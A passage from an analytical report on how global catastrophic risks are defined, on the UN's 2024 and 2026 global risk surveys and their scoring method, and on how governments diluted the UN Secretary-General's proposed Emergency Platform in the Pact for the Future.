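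The definitions also mix events (a new pandemic), conditions (rising inequality) and failures to act ("inaction on climate change"). The UN defines weapons of mass destruction as a class of weapons, but asks respondents how severe the effects would be if the risk "were to occur". It defines "geoengineering disasters" as large-scale manipulation of the climate or weather, so even a successful programme would count. Nuclear war has no entry of its own, and the closest entries are "large-scale war" and "weapons of mass destruction".

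The second UN survey again covered 28 risks in the same five groups, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Keeping the list stable allows comparison between years but also gives the UN a reason not to add new risks.

### Four tests and some hard cases

Together First also came close to publishing a test for inclusion when it noted that its five risks had three features in common: each could threaten humanity's existence, human activity had caused or worsened each, and governments had already grappled with proposed solutions. Used as criteria, these features would oddly exclude asteroids, which people do not cause, and any truly new danger, for which nobody had yet proposed a solution. The Advisory Board took nearly the opposite approach because it was looking for gaps.

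The names and definitions that UN reformers have used imply four other tests: novelty, scale, spread across borders, and the lack of an institution in charge. For scale, the table uses the 10 per cent threshold, as Rhodes and Kemp do.

| Case | Is it new? | Could it kill a tenth of humanity? | Does it cross borders? | Does it lack an institution in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No, but the technology around it is changing | Yes | Yes | Not for prevention; largely for relief |
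| Climate change near central estimates | No | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Extreme climate change | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Organised crime | Only in its methods | No | Yes | Partly |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

**Nuclear war.** The danger dates from the 1940s, so a strict test of novelty excludes it, but an old risk can change. *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape's conclusion to the foundation's 2026 edition, cites the researcher Wilfred Wan on how nuclear forces are becoming entangled with cyber and space systems, where a misunderstanding or technical failure could now lead to nuclear escalation. If that is enough to make nuclear war "emerging", organised crime can qualify too, because criminals also adopt new technology.

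The institutional test is no simpler to apply. For nuclear weapons, the result depends on whether one asks about prevention or relief. They have their own treaties and inspectors, but Rhodes and Kemp found very little provision for helping survivors of a large nuclear war.

**Climate change.** Warming is under way, and governments have dealt with it through the 1992 climate convention and later agreements. Future warming is uncertain. Using projections available in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp gave a range of 2.0 to 4.9 degrees Celsius by 2100, with central estimates between about 2.6 and 3.5 degrees. The tail risk, meaning the small chance of an outcome far worse than the central estimate, includes crossing tipping points. Like T20 Brasil, Rhodes and Kemp found that the climate agreements focus on the average outcome and have no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point or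 recovering from an unforeseen catastrophe.

Mineur and colleagues compare this with the treatment of asteroids, for which a coordinated international response begins once the chance of an impact exceeds 1 per cent. They consider the risk of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the ocean currents that carry warm water north, far higher, yet no similar procedure exists for it. The comparison is a fair criticism of priorities, but the asteroid procedure would be hard to copy. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision from an asteroid's orbit, whereas climate scientists have no agreed probability for a collapse of the currents. A 1 per cent trigger would therefore lead to a dispute over whether it had been reached.

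It makes sense to treat the expected course of climate change and extreme warming as separate cases. Extreme warming has a much stronger claim to be counted as a neglected catastrophic risk, since the expected course already has a treaty, a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Rhodes and Kemp call for research on "tail-risk treaties", agreements about worst cases that would rely on early warning signals.

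**Organised crime** clearly fails the test of scale. It also has an institution, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, even if governments have no overall strategy. The Advisory Board's stronger argument for including it was that crime weakens states, spreads small arms and feeds violent conflict. Crime could therefore make other disasters worse, which would make it a "risk multiplier", the term Together First used for conflict, poverty and inequality, and unaccountable institutions.

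**Solar geoengineering.** The method researchers discuss most is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has done this on a large scale, and a British project that tried to test delivery equipment in 2011 met severe public backlash. A catastrophe would probably come from an interruption in spraying. If the world relied on it for decades and a war then stopped it, the warming it had masked would return quickly, when governments were least able to cope.

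Rhodes and Kemp found no international rules written specifically for solar geoengineering. A 1976 convention, which followed American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam, bans military and other hostile uses, but its text is favourable to peaceful ones. In 2010 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to hold off on large-scale geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until the science was adequate. Their decision is not binding, and the United States does not belong to the biodiversity convention. Respondents to the UN's 2026 survey ranked geoengineering disasters 27th of 28 risks for preparedness, Xinhua reported.

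Each test, used alone, gives a different category. New technologies fit the novelty test, but giant eruptions do not. Eruptions, nuclear war and extreme climate change pass the scale test, but organised crime fails it. Every case in the table passes the test of spread across borders, so that test is too weak to use alone. Geoengineering, extreme climate change and eruptions fit the test of lacking an institution better than nuclear war does. If a risk had to pass all four tests, little would remain except geoengineering and a few other new technologies.

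Scale is the most defensible criterion for a category of catastrophic risks. A novelty criterion could exclude risks that are no longer new but still dangerous. It would have covered nuclear weapons in 1945 but excluded them later, even as arsenals grew. The lack of an institution to manage a risk is more useful for deciding which catastrophic risks need attention first. If scale were the criterion, extreme climate change and geoengineering would be the most disputed cases.

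### Sorting by vulnerability

The lists above consist mainly of hazards, the events or threats that could cause a catastrophe. A rival approach starts with vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that would allow many different hazards to do enormous damage. (The UN uses "Global Vulnerability" in another sense, for a risk that respondents rate as both important and poorly prepared for.)

One such weakness is the dependence of modern societies on a few connected services. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, lists power, water, food, health care, telecommunications and finance. Its subject is disease, but a solar storm or a cyberattack could also disrupt these services by cutting off the electricity that water pumps, hospitals and payment systems need.

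Planning for food shortages illustrates the advantage of this approach. An asteroid impact, a super-volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, and different experts study them. But all three could cool the planet and damage critical infrastructure, so Rhodes and Kemp expect preparations for them to be very similar. A plan to feed people after several failed harvests would be useful in all three. If the category were a list of hazards, three groups might each have to argue for such a plan, and each could cite only the small probability of its own hazard. Together First likewise preferred reforms that would reduce more than one risk.

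Rhodes and Kemp instead drew their vulnerabilities from explanations for the collapse of earlier civilisations, including environmental damage, inequality, rule by a small elite, and falling returns on energy and complexity. They excluded those they had already treated as hazards or considered too theoretical, which left inequality and ecological collapse. Past collapses are the closest precedents available, but none of those societies depended on electricity or worldwide trade. NTI's list of services is easier to use because an official can find out how long a hospital's generators would last, while nobody knows how equal a country must be to survive a catastrophe.

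Sorting risks by vulnerability makes it reasonable to include organised crime, which can weaken the governments and services that people depend on in an emergency. It also makes the category hard to limit. One could argue that almost any policy on poverty, education or corruption makes a society more resilient, so the category might become as wide as the UN's whole agenda.

A list of vulnerabilities is better than a list of hazards for planning relief and recovery, but it does little for prevention. Food stocks do not make a nuclear war less likely, and a stronger power grid does not stop a laboratory from making a dangerous microbe. Preventing such events requires rules for particular weapons and technologies, so a list of hazards is better for planning prevention.

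### Preparing for unknown risks

Including "unknown risks" in a list of hazards gives no guidance on what to do about them. Rhodes and Kemp start from what people would want to protect from any danger: human, animal and plant life and health, and the natural systems that support them. Governments can identify and strengthen the institutions that protect these things before knowing the source of the threat. Rhodes and Kemp give this a higher priority than trying to predict unknown risks, partly because it would help with known ones too. Together First similarly argued that resilience and readiness built now would determine how well institutions coped with unforeseen threats.

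Prediction still has some use. In horizon scanning, specialists look for early signs of change and may include "wild cards", which are unlikely events that would upset their other assumptions. Rhodes and Kemp recommend a wide mix of expertise, because unknown risks may be more likely to arise where different technologies meet. An expert on AI and an expert on viruses might each miss a danger that comes from combining their fields.

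Existing warning systems could also help. Doctors might report an unusual illness before anyone knew that a new chemical or organism had caused it. Several governments and scientific academies already run foresight exercises, and Rhodes and Kemp want a way to combine the results across countries and over time. In 2019 the heads of the UN's agencies, funds and programmes were looking at how to make foresight part of their own work, though not specifically for catastrophic risks.

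## What do the UN's own risk surveys show?

The United Nations has surveyed opinion on 28 global risks twice, in 2024 and in 2026. Both times, respondents rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk. Between the two surveys they became much more worried about large-scale war and AI, and less worried about pandemics. Unlikely catastrophes scored low for importance. In 2024 "space-based events", which include asteroid impacts, came last of the 28, partly because of the way the UN calculates that score.

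### Who answered in 2024

The UN closed its first survey in May 2024 and published the results in July 2025. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. It discarded 511 because they were less than 53 per cent complete, 144 because the respondent had not agreed to take part, and 20 because they were duplicates or did not fit the groups the UN wanted to compare.

The respondents came from 136 countries. Almost three-quarters were risk specialists and academics (436) or people from civil society organisations (387). Another 106 came from business and 86 from the UN itself. Each government could give one response, and 83 of the 193 member states gave a usable one.

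About 46 per cent of respondents were in Europe and Northern America. More than half of humanity lives in the two regions that stretch from Central Asia to Japan and Indonesia, but only 15 per cent of respondents were there. The UN does not mention any weighting to correct for this in its account of its method.

The UN also sought respondents among its own contacts, approaching civil society groups that have official status with its Economic and Social Council and companies that belong to its Global Compact, a UN scheme for responsible business. People with such ties probably think better of international cooperation than the general public does, and many respondents already worked with or for the UN. This affects one of the survey's main findings, that joint action by several governments is the most effective response to global risks. Respondents chose that answer 2,802 times, against 1,577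 for the next most popular.

### What the UN asked

Each respondent rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7 for likelihood and severity. The likelihood rating measured how likely the risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The severity rating ran from "no impact at all" to "extremely severe impact". The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also said when they expected each risk to do serious harm.

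The preparedness questions covered identification, reduction and mitigation. For these questions, the UN randomly assigned each person only five risks to rate, so each risk had about 200 ratings at most (1,111 people × 5 ÷ 28 risks ≈ 198). If answers varied by about 1.5 points around the average, which is common on a seven-point scale, each score would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way. Many of the published preparedness scores differ by less than that.

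### The scores

The table gives the 2024 results for the risks most relevant to this report. Its last column shows whether the UN classed each risk as a Global Vulnerability, meaning one that is important but poorly prepared for.

| Risk | Rank for importance | Importance | Preparedness (1–7) | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale pollution | 2 | 36.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
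| Mis- and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Natural hazards | 4 | 35.0 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Non-state actors, including criminals and terrorists | 18 | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
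| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 | No |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

Environmental risks took five of the first eight places. The United Nations found them at the top in every region, so a different mix of respondents would probably not have changed that result. The middle of the ranking is much less certain, because only 1.3 points separate biorisks in 11th place from AI in 17th. A small change in opinion could reorder the risks between them.

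People could already see many of the risks near the top. When the UN asked about timing, 84 per cent of respondents said that false information was already doing serious harm, and 70 per cent said the same of inaction on climate change. Respondents most commonly expected harm from AI and frontier technologies in one to seven years (42 per cent), and from space-based events between 16 years after the survey and 2050 (35 per cent). The timing question does not suit asteroid impacts, because one is about as likely next year as in 2050.

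Preparedness scores all fell between 3.6 and 4.8. The average was 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, although Guterres wrote in his preface that the world remained "dangerously unprepared". Respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks (4.7) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 for each).

Space-based events scored lowest on both importance and preparedness. The preparedness score may reflect respondents' unfamiliarity with the subject more than institutions' actual readiness. The UN assigned risks at random, so most of those who rated readiness for asteroids and solar storms had probably never worked on either.

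### How the UN derived the Global Vulnerabilities

To find the Global Vulnerabilities, the United Nations plotted the 28 risks on a chart, with importance on one axis and lack of preparedness on the other. It shaded the area where importance was high and preparedness low, and 11 risks fell inside. Disinformation stood apart from the rest because it combined a very high score for importance with a low one for preparedness. The UN arranged the other ten in three clusters:

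- environmental: shortages of natural resources, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and large-scale pollution
- societal: a new pandemic, biorisks and the mass movement of people
- technological: cybersecurity breakdown, AI and frontier technologies, and technology-driven power concentration

Two risks are not on the list: inaction on climate change, because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk, and space-based events, because respondents did not think them important.

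Other omissions are harder to explain. The UN did not publish its cut-offs for high importance and low preparedness, and no pair of cut-offs fits the published scores. Non-state actors scored the same as technology-driven power concentration on importance and lower on preparedness, so any rule for selecting important risks the world is poorly prepared for should have included non-state actors if it included power concentration. The UN may have picked out clusters by eye.

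War and weapons of mass destruction were left off the list, though they scored about the same as some risks on it. War scored higher for importance than biorisks, which made the list, and the same for preparedness. Weapons of mass destruction scored within 0.1 points of AI on both measures. These differences are too small to show that the world is vulnerable to AI but not to nuclear weapons.

The omissions affected the rest of the UN's analysis, because it built four scenarios for the years to 2050 around the Global Vulnerabilities. The scenarios feature collapsing ice shelves, a false video of a country preparing for war, a new pandemic and a worldwide cybersecurity failure. None is mainly about an actual war. The UN meant the scenarios to show the value of cooperation, but it varied the disaster as well as the level of cooperation. The ice shelves collapse in a divided world, while the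 cybersecurity failure hits a united world that fixes it within hours, so a reader cannot tell how much of the better outcome is due to cooperation and how much to an easier problem.

### How the scale treats rare catastrophes

The United Nations describes importance as a "compound measure" of likelihood and severity but does not print the formula. It must have multiplied the two ratings, because inaction on climate change scored 37.2. Each rating goes up to 7, so their sum cannot exceed 14, but their product can reach 49. A risk rated about 6.1 on both scales would score 37.2.

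Multiplying likelihood ratings by severity ratings resembles calculating expected loss, but ratings work differently from probabilities and deaths. The UN did not attach percentages or death tolls to its scales, so the ratings in the following invented example are guesses at how a reasonable respondent might answer.

| | Likely disaster | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 | 80% | 1% |
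| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Likelihood rating | 6 | 2 |
| Severity rating | 4 | 7 |
| Importance score | 6 × 4 = 24 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 10 million |

The rare catastrophe has 12.5 times the expected deaths but little more than half the importance score. A score of 14 would put it well below all 28 risks in the real survey.

The main reason is that a seven-point scale compresses large differences. A rating of 7 is seven times a rating of 1, but a near-certain event is at least 10,000 times as likely as a globally catastrophic asteroid impact before 2050. On the severity scale, a disaster that killed a billion people would probably get a 7, and human extinction could not score higher. If everyone rated an event "extremely unlikely" and "extremely severe", it would score 7, while an event in the middle of both scales would score 16.

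A scale on which each step stood for a tenfold difference would avoid much of this. A likelihood of 7 could mean near certainty, 6 about 10 per cent and 5 about 1 per cent, while a severity of 7 could mean a billion deaths and 4 a million. One would then add the ratings instead of multiplying them, because adding steps multiplies the quantities they represent. The likely disaster would score 7 + 4 = 11 and the rare catastrophe 5 + 7 = 12. That one-step difference represents a factor of ten, which is close to the true ratio of 12.5.

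Even with a better scale, the results would depend on what respondents know. Few people can say whether the chance of an event is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and if asked to choose, they could give guesses that are mistaken for measurements. The score of 23.4 for space-based events suggests that such guesses can be far off. Since severity cannot exceed 7, the average likelihood rating must have been at least 3.3, not far below "neither likely nor unlikely". That rating is plausible for a damaging solar storm but much too high for a catastrophic asteroid impact.

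The UN also asked respondents to choose and rank the five risks that multilateral institutions should deal with first. This question involves no multiplication, so a respondent could put an unlikely catastrophe at the top. However, the UN does not use the answers in its ranking of the most important risks.

### War in the 2026 survey

The UN published its second Global Risk Report on 15 September 2026. The report draws on about 1,300 survey responses from 155 countries, collected between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). About 36 per cent of respondents expected large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent expected this within seven years.

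News reports agreed that war had climbed 16 places since 2024, but not all of them specified the ranking. Xinhua and Hürriyet Daily News reported a rise in imminence, meaning how soon respondents expected the harm. A UN News story, reprinted as allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), mentioned only "the rankings" and opened with the claim that war now "tops their list of fears". The 16 places must refer to imminence, because war was already 10th for importance in the 2024 scores and could have risen nine places at most.

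On its page for the 2026 report, the United Nations lists inaction on climate change, not war, as "the single most important of all 28 risks", and the UN News story also reports this further down. But war did become more important to respondents. allAfrica reported that it was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures, which were importance, imminence, connection with other risks and lack of preparedness. Since climate inaction ranked first for importance, war must have ranked between second and sixth, a rise of four to eight places.

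The figure of 36 per cent is the share of respondents who expected serious effects from a large war within a year, not the probability of a world war. Respondents may have had different wars in mind, including some already under way. The UN's definition in 2024 included wars within a single country, and a regional war can affect much of humanity through food and fuel prices.

The surveys also do not show that this expectation has more than doubled since the first one. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents expected serious harm from war in one to seven years, and people who thought the harm had already begun were counted separately. The 76 per cent in 2026 seems to cover the whole period up to seven years.

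The shift was still too broad for one question to explain. War and geopolitical tensions ranked among the ten most important risks in all seven regions. They were in the top five in six regions, compared with only one region two years earlier. Weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania.

Part of the change could come from a different mix of respondents. The UN kept the 2024 answers anonymous, so it cannot tell how many people changed their minds.

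### Pandemics, AI and preparedness in 2026

Pandemics and biorisks fell more in importance than any other risks. In 2024, both were among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and one or the other was in the top ten in Latin America and the Caribbean and in Sub-Saharan Africa. By 2026, neither was in the top ten in any region. The United Nations attributed this to a shift in attention six years after COVID-19.

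Xinhua reported that biodiversity decline fell 17 places in the ranking of risks by imminence and large-scale pollution fell 10. A global financial crisis and a collapse of supply chains each rose 12 places.

Concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply, as did concern about the power they concentrate in a few hands. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia worried more about AI and the growing power of technology companies. Of all the groups of risks, respondents thought international institutions were least prepared for technological ones, which was largely true in 2024 as well. In this table, 1st means best prepared. The 2024 ranks follow the order in the UN's table, where rounding hides some of the differences.

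| Risk | Preparedness rank, 2024 | Preparedness rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-driven power concentration | 23rd | 22nd |
| AI and frontier technologies | 21st | 24th |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 27th | 26th |
| Geoengineering disasters | 22nd | 27th |
| Large-scale war | 15th | 23rd or lower |

Respondents' rating of readiness for war fell further than their rating for any of the four technological risks. This fits Guterres's remark in the foreword, quoted by allAfrica, that people now see the institutions expected to respond as "less able to act". Readiness for war depends heavily on whether the major powers cooperate, so respondents may have rated it lower because relations between those powers had worsened.

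The UN also counted 705 connections between risks and found that the strongest was between geopolitical tensions and war, as in 2024. Each of the 28 risks could lead to any of the other 27, which makes 756 possible connections. If the UN counted each direction separately, respondents identified 93 per cent of them. With so many connections, only their strength is much use for deciding which risks to tackle first.

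Eighty-six per cent of respondents said that funding for reducing risks was inadequate. In 2024, when respondents could choose at most two barriers for each risk, inadequate funding had ranked seventh. Weak governance or coordination ranked first and a lack of political consensus second. The two results are compatible, because someone can consider funding inadequate and still think disagreement between governments is the greater obstacle.

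### Comparison with the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, began publishing its own risk report long before the UN did. It released the 21st edition in January 2026, after surveying more than 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036.

Conflict also led the near-term results in the World Economic Forum's survey. Asked about 2026, 18 per cent of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade, finance and technology as weapons, and 14 per cent chose armed conflict involving states. Both had climbed eight places in a year, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). The 14 per cent does not contradict the UN's 36 per cent, because the Forum's respondents chose one risk from a long list, while the UN's answered separately about the timing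 of each risk.

The UN's importance score uses a single horizon, 2050, so it cannot show how risk rankings differ between the short and long term. The World Economic Forum, which uses several periods, found that the harmful effects of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Environmental risks fell in the short-term ranking but still led the ten-year one. A similar difference could explain why climate change stayed first for importance in the UN's survey while war rose so far in imminence.

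The agreement between the two surveys is weak evidence about the dangers themselves, because both organisations asked similar kinds of people, who had followed the same news. Neither survey suggests much concern about rare natural catastrophes. The Forum's respondents ranked non-weather natural disasters, such as earthquakes and eruptions, 33rd on the ten-year list. In 2024 the UN's respondents ranked space-based events last and natural hazards fourth, but the natural hazards entry combined earthquakes and eruptions with weather.

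### Why ask about perceptions?

In the 2026 edition, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the UN states that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". It does not present the results as a forecast. In the first edition, the UN argued that perceptions matter because they influence which actions are possible and "determine support for policy responses". It accepted that technical assessments are also important, but thought perceptions shape how people choose between many connected risks.

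The survey is useful for tracking how concern about each risk changes. Fundraisers for pandemic preparedness need to know that interest is falling, and diplomats planning talks on AI can use the evidence that concern is rising in both Europe and Asia. The rankings are a weaker basis for setting priorities, though Guterres came close to endorsing that use when he called the 2026 edition "the evidence that must inform our choices". An institution that followed the rankings would have moved money away from pandemics in 2026, although nothing in the survey shows that a pandemic had become less likely or that the world was better protected.

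The UN cautioned that the environmental risks that had slipped down the list were less visible but no less dangerous, and that issues which lose attention often lose funding too, allAfrica reported. The same warning applies to pandemics, and even more to catastrophes that have not happened in living memory and so have never had much attention.

The rankings would be more useful alongside technical estimates. If specialists considered a risk far more serious than respondents did, that would suggest the risk was being neglected. The UN already had the Pardee Center's likelihood estimates, which would have allowed part of this comparison, but it did not print them next to the respondents' ratings.

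## What became of the proposed UN emergency platform?

Governments never approved the Emergency Platform, Guterres's 2021 proposal for organising the world's response to a large crisis. Drafts of the Pact for the Future included the idea at least until late August 2024. When governments adopted the Pact that September, they asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response with its existing powers.

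### What counts as a complex global shock

Guterres set out the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). According to Kosolapova, an adviser at IISD, he launched it on 9 March 2023 as one of eleven policy briefs for the Summit of the Future. The brief defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects in several sectors. A famine in one region would not normally qualify, nor would a worldwide problem that a single specialised agency could handle.

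Guterres counted at least two such shocks so far this century. One was the COVID-19 pandemic. The other was the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, when problems with food, energy and finance made each other worse and affected over a billion people. The brief lists seven kinds of event that could cause another:

- a large climatic or environmental event
- a pandemic with effects well beyond health
- the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent
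- a disruption to world flows of goods, people or finance
- a destructive cyberattack or a loss of digital connectivity
- an event in outer space that disrupts critical systems on Earth
- an unforeseen "black swan" event

The list does not mention AI or war, nuclear or otherwise, although its last item could cover almost anything. Wars can also cause several of the listed disruptions. In *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, Hoffman (2024), a UN specialist at The New School in New York, traces part of the 2022 crisis to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Under the brief's definition, the UN could have convened a platform on food and fuel prices without taking up the war.

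The definition has no minimum death toll. A chart in the Spanish edition of the UN brief, *Reforzar la respuesta internacional en caso de crisis mundiales complejas* (2023), attributes 15 million deaths to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2 per cent of humanity, about a fiftieth of the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe. Guterres therefore designed the platform for crises much smaller than that threshold. It would depend on working governments, communications and agencies with staff to spare, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might leave too little of any of these.

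### From trigger to closure

The Spanish edition of the brief has a diagram of five steps: assessment, consultation, activation, engagement and delivery. The brief gives no example, so suppose a cyberattack shut down payment systems and ports on several continents, so that food shipments stopped and importers could not pay for new ones. The platform would then work roughly as follows.

1. **Assessment.** The Secretary-General would consider how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it had reached, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing body could deal with it. The brief mentions possible measures, such as the number of people harmed, but sets no thresholds.
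2. **Consultation.** He would consult the President of the General Assembly, national authorities or regional organisations, and the international bodies responsible for the sectors affected. He would also consult the President of the Security Council "as appropriate". None of them could veto the platform.
3. **Activation.** If he decided to go ahead, agencies with relevant expertise would lend staff from a list prepared in advance. This task team would write a response strategy, and the UN would pay the initial running costs from existing funds.
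4. **Engagement.** The Secretary-General would choose whom to invite. In this case he might bring together the worst-hit governments, international lenders, banks, shipping companies and computer security experts.
5. **Delivery.** Each participant would make a specific commitment. A company might lend engineers, for example, and a government might lift a restriction on food exports. The Secretary-General would press participants to keep their promises and report regularly to the General Assembly.

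The diagram has no step for closing the platform. The Secretary-General would convene it for a fixed period and could extend it "for such time as necessary". Once he let it lapse, the borrowed staff would presumably return to their agencies. His 2021 proposal called for criteria for ending a platform and for regular exercises to test it, but the brief contains neither.

Guterres asked the General Assembly for a "standing authority" to convene platforms "automatically". Under the brief, a person would still weigh the evidence and decide whether to convene a platform. "Automatically" seems to mean only that the Secretary-General would not need a new mandate from governments for each crisis.

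Some commenters on the plan wanted fixed measures that would trigger the platform automatically and keep politics out of the decision. Hoffman reports that Guterres deliberately avoided numerical criteria because he thought such data could be misleading. A threshold based on deaths would not be met in the early days of a cyberattack, when few people had died but food was already running short. But a Secretary-General with full discretion might hesitate to convene a platform on a crisis that a powerful state had caused.

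The platform could not have given orders to governments or companies. Each state would have kept the main responsibility for people on its territory, and the Security Council and the specialised agencies would have kept their roles. The platform would have concentrated on "high-level convening and advocacy", so in the example others would have had to repair the payment systems and unload the ships.

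Guterres argued that such advocacy had been missing during COVID-19. International organisations had quickly set up schemes for sharing vaccines, but distribution was still very uneven, and they could not persuade leaders to correct it. A platform would have given the UN a regular place to make that case and to record who had promised what. It is much less certain that this would have changed the outcome, because leaders of rich countries knew poorer ones were short of vaccines and still put their own populations first. The brief contains no evidence that another forum would have altered that choice.

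### How governments rewrote the proposal

The proposal changed with nearly every draft of the Pact. In January 2024 the text encouraged the Secretary-General to develop protocols and to convene "an Emergency Platform" when a shock occurred. The May draft went further and requested that he "convene and operationalize emergency platforms". Hoffman explains that the plural and the lowercase were meant to show that each crisis would get its own temporary platform rather than a branch of one institution.

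From July the drafts no longer asked the Secretary-General directly to convene an emergency platform, only to produce the protocols for convening one. Negotiators also added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles. In the August draft they specified that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock". They also weakened the Secretary-General's general role in crises from coordinating the multilateral system to "promot[ing] the coordination" of it.

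The July draft asked him to "develop" the protocols, and the August draft asked him to "present" them to member states for consideration. Hoffman thinks the new verb hints that the protocols already existed. It could equally mean that governments wanted to examine them before anyone used them.

Germany and Namibia led the negotiations. In a letter of 27 August, Gertze (2024), Namibia's ambassador to the UN, put the August draft under a silence procedure until 3 September. Governments adopted the Pact without the request for protocols on 22 September, less than four weeks after the letter. The table compares the August draft, which Hoffman reproduces, with the adopted wording in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a web page that tracks progress on the adopted request.

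| Point | Draft of 27 August 2024 | Adopted Action 54(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Task for the Secretary-General | "Present for the consideration of Member States protocols" | "Consider approaches to strengthen the United Nations system response" |
| What the task concerns | "convening and operationalizing emergency platforms" | The response to "complex global shocks", with no mention of platforms |
| Powers | No explicit limit to existing powers, but "full respect" for the mandates of UN bodies | "within existing authorities" |
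| Role of member states | To consider the protocols | "in consultation with Member States" |
| Starting and ending | "criteria for triggering and phasing out emergency platforms" | Nothing |
| Duration | "a finite period", and never a standing institution | Nothing |
| Other UN bodies | Platforms must support and complement them, and not "affect or interfere with" their roles | The approach "supports, complements and does not duplicate" their response |
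| Security Council | Named, with its role in peace and security | Covered only as one of the "principal organs" |
| Humanitarian coordination | Full respect for the UN's coordinating role | The same, in almost identical words |

The biggest change is in the first row. The August draft would have required the Secretary-General to produce a document that governments could accept, amend or reject. He can satisfy the adopted wording by studying the subject and consulting governments, even if nothing changes as a result. The phrase "within existing authorities" also rules out the standing authority he had asked for.

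Almost all the surviving text protects existing bodies. The clauses limiting a platform were dropped along with the platform itself. As a result, a Secretary-General who convenes a crisis group under existing powers, as Guterres did in 2022, has no criteria in Action 54(a) to follow for starting or closing it.

The drafts do not show which governments wanted the change. Hoffman, writing just before the summit, said the main critics were China and the G77, a coalition of developing countries, and the most vocal supporters were countries in western and northern Europe. He thought the successive changes had eased the critics' concerns and expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but they agreed only that the Secretary-General should consider one.

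Some news coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024) reported that the Pact included measures "to mount an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks", but Action 54(a) does not require anyone to respond to a particular shock.

### Objections to the platform

Some developing countries insisted that a platform must not become a way to intervene in their affairs. The brief answers most of this objection by promising full respect for sovereignty, and the platform could not have sent anyone into a country or forced a government to do anything. But the Secretary-General only had to consult the "relevant national authorities" before convening a platform, and could have gone ahead if they objected. The July draft addressed that gap by referring to national consent.

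A related worry is that poor countries could not risk refusing a platform's requests. The brief includes "a significant policy shift" among the commitments that participants might make, and international lenders would take part alongside governments that owed them money. The brief does not propose making loans conditional on such commitments. But lenders already have this kind of influence over indebted countries, and a platform might have given them another occasion to use it.

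**An open-ended emergency power.** The German journalist Häring (2024), writing from outside the negotiations, made a harsher version of the complaint. In *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, he called the plan a power grab that would turn the UN into a "quasi-world government". He wrote that Guterres wanted to declare a global emergency at will and choose which people and organisations would lead the response.

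Guterres sought authority to call a meeting, appoint a team of borrowed experts and ask for pledges. These powers differ in kind from those of a government that declares a state of emergency, which can usually suspend rights or issue decrees. He did not even request the power to declare an emergency, which the World Health Organization has for health.

Häring's account of how much would be left to one official is better supported. Under the brief, the Secretary-General alone would decide whether an event qualified, whom to invite and how long to continue. The brief says only that the relevant considerations "could include" four factors, so these are not binding. The Secretary-General would have to report to the General Assembly, but the Assembly would not have to approve an extension, and the brief sets no maximum length. It is therefore fair to call the platform "open-ended", but not to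 call it an "emergency power".

Negotiators could have fixed this without abandoning the idea, for example by having a platform expire after six months unless the General Assembly voted to continue it. The July and August drafts moved in that direction by including criteria for phasing out platforms.

**Duplication.** UN agencies and their partners already have procedures for large humanitarian emergencies. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the main humanitarian organisations, has protocols for rapidly expanding aid. IASC (2024) describes their phases, the criteria for activating and deactivating them, and the deadlines for internal measures. The UN's senior humanitarian official activates the protocols after consulting colleagues, including the UN's coordinator for the country concerned. The humanitarian organisations' rules for deactivation were more complete than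 those the brief proposed.

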